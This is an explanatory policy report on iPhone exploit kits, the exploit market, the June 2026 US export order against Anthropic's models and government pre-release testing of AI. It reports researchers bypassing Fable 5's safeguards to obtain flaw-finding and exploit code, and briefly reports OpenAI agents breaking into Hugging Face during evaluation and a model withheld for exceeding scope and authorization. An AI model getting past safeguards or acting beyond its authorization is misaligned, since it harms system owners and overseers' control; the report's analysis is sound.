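Google first found parts of the iOS exploit kit in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using them. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the kit against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites, where it searched phones for cryptocurrency wallet passwords. iVerify, a phone security company, estimated that the kit had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's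 *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026).

iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* judges that the kit was "very likely" American, and that someone leaked or stole it before it was resold. Rocky Cole, the company's co-founder, based this partly on the quality of the code and on comments in native English with the kind of inside jokes he knew from American defence contractors. That is suggestive, but a skilled British or Australian team could have written similar comments.

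The technical evidence is stronger, though it points to a developer, not a country. Coruna attacks two flaws that unknown hackers used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own staff's phones. The shared flaws alone prove little, because their details had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. But Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) compared the code and found that one of Coruna's exploits was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. Four others used the same framework, and the developers had written two of those after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. Russia's government attributed Triangulation to the United States, and the NSA declined to comment.

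Some press reports have connected Coruna to Trenchant, which is plausible, but the public record does not establish a link. The kit's newest exploits date from about the end of 2023, when Williams was selling, and Operation Zero's customers include the Russian government. But neither the charges nor the Justice Department's announcement of the sentence mentions Coruna, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. A sale by Williams also would not by itself explain why the first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer rather than a Russian spy.

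Cole called Coruna a potential "EternalBlue moment". As with EternalBlue, much of the harm came after patches were released. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws the kit exploited in January 2024, over a year before Google caught anyone using the kit, which did not work on the latest software. An exploit can still be valuable to a thief trying to hack thousands of ordinary phones after it has lost its value to a spy agency.

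Criminal use grew during 2026. Researchers disclosed a second iPhone kit, DarkSword, in March, and a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an infection that began when an advertisement loaded while the user was scrolling. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traces a single advertising operation that used kits from both families to more than 480 web domains, with targets in over 47 countries. Nearly one in 900 scans that consumers ran with iVerify's product showed signs of spyware. People who scan their phones probably have more reason than most to worry, so the rate among all iPhones may be lower. In December, WhatsApp said it would require users on vulnerable versions of iPhone software to update, according to *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (The Hacker News, 2026).

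### How the exploit market works

Most exploits for sale start with a researcher who finds a flaw while working alone or for a company like Trenchant. Some researchers sell directly to an intelligence agency or police force. Others sell to a broker, who tests the exploit and finds a government buyer. techUK (2025), a trade association for British technology companies, lists other services in the same market, such as writing malware and hacking on a customer's behalf.

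A buyer wants to see an exploit before paying for it, but once the seller shows how it works, the buyer no longer needs to pay. The buyer also can't be sure that the seller won't sell it again, which would make discovery more likely.

Under Williams's contracts, the broker paid a first instalment after checking that the code worked, and promised more for as long as it kept working. This arrangement gives sellers a reason to keep the flaw secret, because they lose the later payments if the software's maker patches it. One contract also included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, since even a small software update can break an exploit.

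Exclusivity terms bind only the seller. Trenchant's customers paid for tools that were supposed to go only to them and their allies, but at least one tool ended up with a broker in South Korea. A government that buys an exclusive exploit cannot reliably check whether anyone else has obtained it.

Some buyers publish the most they will pay for exploits. These buyers have included Zerodium, an American broker; Crowdfense, which is based in the United Arab Emirates; and Apple, which pays researchers so that it can fix the flaws.

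| Buyer | Year | Highest published offer for a phone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2015 | $1 million |
| Zerodium | 2019 | $2.5 million |
| Operation Zero | 2023 | $20 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | $7 million |
| Apple | 2025 | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |

The offers are partly advertising, and only a complete, reliable attack that needs no action from the victim earns the top price. Operation Zero's offers started at $200,000. The company promised Williams just over $4 million for eight tools, an average of about $500,000 each. A thief may also have to accept less than a legitimate seller. Williams thought two of the tools were worth $35 million to Trenchant.

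All of these offers date from before Claude Mythos Preview, so they can't show what AI has done to prices. Prices had already risen steeply by then, largely because phone makers had made their products harder to break into. AI should make exploits for poorly maintained software much cheaper, as Epoch AI's $1,000 Firefox exploits suggest. The price of a good iPhone exploit could rise or fall. AI lowers the cost of searching for flaws, but it may also leave fewer of them to sell, as Green expects. Buyers would also pay less for an exploit they expected to last three months instead of three years, and more of the price should move from the first instalment to the later ones.

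### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. It has no power to ban them, and most of the governments involved want to keep buying them. Participants adopted a code for governments at a conference in Paris in April 2025. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) describes the code as "voluntary and non-binding".

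The code addresses states as regulators of the industry, as its customers and as users of its products. The French Foreign Ministry lists the code's four principles as accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Accountability means that states should hold companies and their own agencies to the law. Precision means using the tools in ways that avoid unintended harm. Oversight means checking that each use is lawful and proportionate, and transparency mainly means knowing who supplies whom.

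Twenty-one governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Italy, supported the code at the conference, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *International code targets responsible cyber intrusion use* (2025). The number soon rose to 25 and had reached 27 by December 2025. Belgium was one of the later signatories. The conference brought together 45 states and international organisations (French Foreign Ministry, 2025), so many participants did not sign at first. Neither Russia nor Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, was among the first 21.

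In November 2026, fourteen governments adopted a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines carry no penalties. The United States backed them, but human rights groups said they fall short (Starks 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

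Any pressure on companies will have to come from governments that license exports and choose suppliers. A government can refuse to buy from a company that sells carelessly, which could matter a good deal to one with mostly Western customers. Such pressure gives Operation Zero no reason to change, because the broker advertises to buyers outside NATO. It would not have stopped Williams either, since he was already breaking the law and Trenchant's own rules limited its sales to allied governments. A requirement that contractors log every copy of an exploit and let someone outside the company investigate a leak would be more relevant to his case.

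## Export controls and other legal powers over AI models

When NSA staff write an exploit, it belongs to the government, which can classify it and prosecute anyone who takes a copy home. A frontier model usually belongs to a company that trained it with private money and sells access to the public. To control who uses such a model, officials need a law that covers private property. The main candidates in American law are security classification, the Defense Production Act and export control. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export control against Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

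### What each power can reach

The 2009 executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone else produces for it. Officials can therefore classify their own tests of a model, the software flaws they find using it, or a special version that a company builds for an intelligence agency. They normally can't classify the commercial model, because the government didn't make it and doesn't own it.

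Congress has made exceptions for some private work, but they fit general-purpose models poorly. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons no matter who thinks of it. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep a patent application secret, but AI companies protect their weights by keeping them secret, so they don't need to patent them. Even if Congress wrote a new exception for AI, classifying a model would end its sale to the public.

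The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers, and allocate scarce goods and services for national defence. This could give the NSA computing time on a frontier model ahead of other customers. It is less clear that officials could use the act to obtain a model without its safeguards. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and the developer would argue that an unrestricted version is a different product.

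The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export controls let the government block foreign use of a model. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its rules also cover some transfers inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Export control suits a state that wants to keep a model from its rivals while its own companies continue to sell it, but a licence requirement gives the state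 no right to use the model.

### The abandoned control on model weights

The US government first tried to control exports of AI models by restricting their weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any country, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, according to JD Supra. Open-weight models were exempt, which made sense because foreigners could already download them.

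In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. Many commentators have wrongly described the rule as rescinded in May 2025.

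Enforcing the rule would have affected companies that copied their model weights to data centres abroad. It would not have stopped foreigners from using Claude, because Anthropic's customers send questions over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. So in June 2026 the government had no rule about access to models, and it had promised not to use the one it had about weights.

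### June 2026, day by day

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block most hacking requests. The US government had helped test those safeguards, and Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying officials had approved the release. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out any mandatory licence.

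Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who later sued over the order, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

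Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Older Claude models stayed available. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The next two weeks went as follows:

- **14 June:** More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.
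- **15 June:** Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington, as they did almost daily during the dispute.
- **16 June:** Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, so outsiders could finally read which laws it cited.
- **18 June:** Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order's legal basis and evidence.
- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government.

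On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put their number at more than 100 companies and institutions. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked it to limit the release.

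On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### The terms of the withdrawal

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic. The company would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that he set no criteria for reimposing it and promised neither a hearing nor an appeal.

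Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) details what the company offered. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for tests. It also promised to report serious bypasses and to share its findings on attackers before publishing them.

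These promises cover much more than the flaw that Amazon found. Some continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so they were not all a result of the order. Still, Anthropic made the promises public on the day it got its models back, and the government kept the means to enforce them.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was more specific. He said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Another report suggested that officials worried about a China-linked group that had gained access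 to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this claim came from a single source and that, according to Anthropic, nobody in government raised the concern.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. By 30 June it had tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the flaws that Amazon had reported. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the single exploit demonstration. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed Fable 5 for anything in Amazon's report.

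Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the underlying model was too dangerous even with strong safeguards, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its evaluation.

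Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, distinguishes two ways to decide when to control a model. A government can consider how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass added nothing, so the first approach would not justify the order. The second would have justified similar letters about GPT-5.5 and several other models, but Commerce did not send any.

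The government has a better argument if it was judging the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. Even a harmless bypass shows that those safeguards have gaps. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Hoefer adds that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

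This argument justifies some caution, but it doesn't explain the timing. Officials knew about the barrier and the model behind it before 9 June, and nobody had found a universal bypass by 12 June. The argument is also a better reason to demand stronger safeguards than to ban every foreign user. Sacks says the government first asked for better safeguards, but Reuters reports that officials didn't contact Anthropic until the day of the letter, so the company had at most a few hours to respond.

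The order also interrupted defensive security work. Mythos 5 had been available only to vetted organisations, which were using it to find and fix flaws, and they lost access for two weeks. A control of this kind is also useful only for a limited time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in hacking ability.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. That is a good argument against controlling open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker one against controlling a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic cut off every user in the world within hours, which no government could do with chips that had already shipped.

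### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

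BIS imposes such a requirement through an *is-informed letter*, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern specific customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

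Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, although the regulation he cited is about the spies of a few countries. A ban based on nationality would have stopped few determined spies, because a Chinese intelligence officer can pretend to be American online as easily as Canadian. The government could defend the letter's breadth by pointing out that spies can pose as citizens of other countries, but this is a weak defence if they can also pose as Americans. The order kept the models from such spies only because Anthropic cut off everyone's access.

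The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler, describing how BIS handles is-informed letters, said in July that there had been no interagency review and that such a letter did not need one. If the government also relies on the act's emerging technology provision, it still has to show that Congress allowed it to skip the process under that provision.

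A larger legal difficulty is that someone must export something before BIS can require a licence. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might have been controlling:

| Object of the control | People affected | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Fits existing law best |
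| Dangerous answers, such as exploit code | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtful |

Lutnick's order covered all use, although BIS had told companies for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the users did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies had relied on this advice to build their cloud businesses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that gave this advice, all still on the bureau's website in June.

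Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export inside the United States requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. In 2016 BIS explained that a release has to reveal something about the technology, and that theoretical access is not enough. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, design or source code.

Commerce could answer that users can extract the technology indirectly. In *distillation*, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, which makes it awkward for the company to dismiss the danger. But a skilled programmer can similarly reconstruct part of a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States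 as a deemed export. It is hard to see why copying a model through its answers should be treated more strictly.

The theory about dangerous answers avoids this problem, because the user receives the answer. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Exploit code, or instructions for building a hacking tool, might qualify. But Lutnick named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and he didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help make. A control on answers would also have let foreigners keep using Fable 5 to write essays or ordinary software. To justify a complete ban under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

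Many lawyers see further evidence against the order in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the bill would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. It would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This evidence is suggestive, but one chamber's vote doesn't settle what an older law means, and Congress sometimes passes bills to remove doubt.

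The government might have used its sanctions powers instead. The Treasury has already used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a court might decide that a model's answers are exempt too. The Treasury also has no close equivalent to the is-informed letter.

### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

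Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its authority under both the export control act and the emergency powers act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were exempt informational materials.

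Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether using a model is an export.

An is-informed letter is hard to challenge because it takes effect within hours, while a lawsuit takes months, and the government can withdraw the letter before a court rules. The developer has the most to lose, but it also has reason to negotiate rather than sue when officials can restore its product in a few weeks. Most of the legal arguments above favour Legion, but they would not stop Commerce from sending a similar letter.

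### The charge of political targeting

The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In February and March 2026 it had declared the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. When the June order came, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said that "every passing day" proved the department had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. In August a federal judge found the February and March measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

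Other facts fit that explanation less well. The first warning came from Amazon, which has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. The government had helped to test Fable 5 and apparently allowed its release, which would be odd if it was starting a campaign against Anthropic. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, although this was a request, whereas they threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. They lifted the controls within 18 days, while the earlier dispute was still in court.

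Anthropic also caused some of the alarm itself. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote of the company, "If you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

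The public evidence doesn't settle this. Officials may have had a genuine fear about Fable 5 and also responded more harshly because the company was Anthropic. The August ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned different measures and can't show why Lutnick acted in June. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether he treated Anthropic like its competitors. He acted through a private letter without publishing a standard, so the administration has little evidence to offer in its defence even if it acted in good faith.

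Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. The company complained that officials had followed no transparent process and applied no technical standard in issuing the June order.

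### What has followed since June

As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor the Commerce Department appears to have set a general rule for when the government may restrict access to a frontier model. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of the control list, which would at least let every developer know what to expect.

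The Remote Access Security Act was in the Senate's banking committee in spring 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. The bill would address the objection that remote access isn't an export. Officials would still have to decide whether a model is a controlled item and how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it.

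The general rule on remote access that BIS issued in November applies to chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Because the licence covers the physical shipment of chips, BIS can limit the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad without claiming that renting a computer is an export.

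The same rule removed the old control on model weights. No entry on the control list now names them, even though weights are the part of a model that export law fits best and that a rival state would most want to steal. The restrictions on military intelligence users still apply, and BIS can still send a developer an is-informed letter.

BIS's power to restrict models affects developers even when BIS doesn't use it. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward when the executive order is voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS can restrict the spread of a company's models if the company ignores the order's procedure, and that developers now know this.

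## Government testing of AI models before release

The procedure Kessler meant comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The order invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Officials have classified the tests and decided not to publish the rules for them, so much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

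### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director (acting for the Pentagon) and the CISA director (acting for Homeland Security) to set up the tests within 60 days. They had to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI.

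Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, though the wording is unclear about whether the director rules on each model or only sets the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as a gatekeeper and notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered.

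Their second task was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early

Under the order, the testing window is the 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the public might wait longer than 30 days. News reports usually describe the window as the 30 days before release. The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming or run out of time.

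The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. Commerce could therefore demand an export licence for Fable 5 ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if the voluntary tests became a licensing requirement.

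### The draft that Trump dropped

Some officials had compared their plans for AI to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines before sale. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an earlier version of the order, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would threaten the American lead over China.

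The May draft was stronger mainly because it gave the government up to 90 days with a model. But it too called the tests voluntary and ruled out a licence, so the lobbying shortened the maximum review by two months without changing the basic design. Those two months matter commercially because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in hacking ability. A 90-day review could have used up half of that lead.

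Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged lawmakers to pay for tests at the Commerce Department and to reject compulsory approval of models before release. OpenAI said the same week that it would comply with the order, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

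### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

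Companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define which abilities or risks qualify. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part. They asked companies to submit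 models that are nearly ready for release, so that the government tests something close to what customers will get.

The limit on employees addresses a real danger, because a model can do harm before its release. This summer, OpenAI was still evaluating an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a company will usually have used a nearly finished model internally for some time before the 30 days begin, and the limit does not cover that period.

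The framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order makes no such exception. This is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is most valuable for open models. The exclusion does have practical reasons, since the leading open models are Chinese and their developers are unlikely to give them to the NSA. Nolan found that American companies that publish weights still worry about being left out, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

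### Who does the testing

The order gives the NSA the most important decision, and in August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access to all models would go well beyond the order's testing window, which applies only to covered models that developers choose to share. A sensible argument for broader access is that nobody can be sure a model falls below the threshold without testing it.

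Other accounts put the Commerce Department in charge of the reviews. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said so in October and added that officials had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, most recently, Google. Both accounts could be right if Commerce deals with the companies while the NSA controls the classified benchmark.

The obvious body within Commerce to test models is CAISI, which was already doing so before the order. Tokenfeed, an anonymous website, reports in *The government gets early access to AI* that CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had carried out more than 40 evaluations. Developers gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the underlying models could do.

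CAISI's work has since become less public. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

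During a dispute in June, Kessler referred questions about the government's evaluation to CAISI. If CAISI's staff answer to the White House, outsiders have less reason to believe that such an evaluation is purely technical, and they can't check it if it is unpublished.

### Releases in stages

The government's influence over releases began before the framework existed. In June, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI agreed and gave the government a preview, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* (US News) reports that the first customers were a small group the administration had approved. The restricted release lasted two weeks, according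 to De Mooy.

Releasing a powerful model in stages is a reasonable precaution because it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. But when officials approve the customers, they also decide which businesses can use the best model first. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access to frontier models and found no published criteria for choosing them. A security company without early access could lose business to a competitor that has it, and never learn why it was left out.

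Developers also hold models back on their own initiative. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). In that case the public learned which model the company had withheld and why.

### The report of rejected models

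On 6 December, Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that the administration had privately "rejected or pulled back several models". According to the article, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime".

VandeHei doesn't attribute these statements to anyone, not even an unnamed official. He presents the article as what he learned during a week in Washington and San Francisco. He co-founded Axios and has good access to senior people, which is a reason to take the report seriously, but readers can't judge whether his sources took part in the decisions or heard about them secondhand. He doesn't name any rejected model or its developer, or say when or why it was rejected.

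The wording is also vague. The order gives officials no power to reject a model, so "rejected" could mean anything from advice that a company accepted to the threat of another export order. "Pulled back" could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. If VandeHei was counting those, there may be few secret cases or none. His emphasis on secrecy suggests he meant others, and a company that had agreed to drop a model would have little reason to announce it.

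The NSA responded publicly to another claim in the same article, that the administration had asked AI companies to pause research that might help break encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency pushed back on 8 December. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted the same day that the agency had not said whether it asked for a pause. The NSA's statement that it isn't slowing AI conflicts with VandeHei's general account. But no official appears to have said publicly whether the government has rejected any models, so the report that it has remains unconfirmed.

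### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on how their companies would police themselves. He called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the leaders of the "Super Intelligence Force":

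- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden role in reviewing models "almost certainly" helped Clayton get the job, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Clayton's seniority would also explain the choice.

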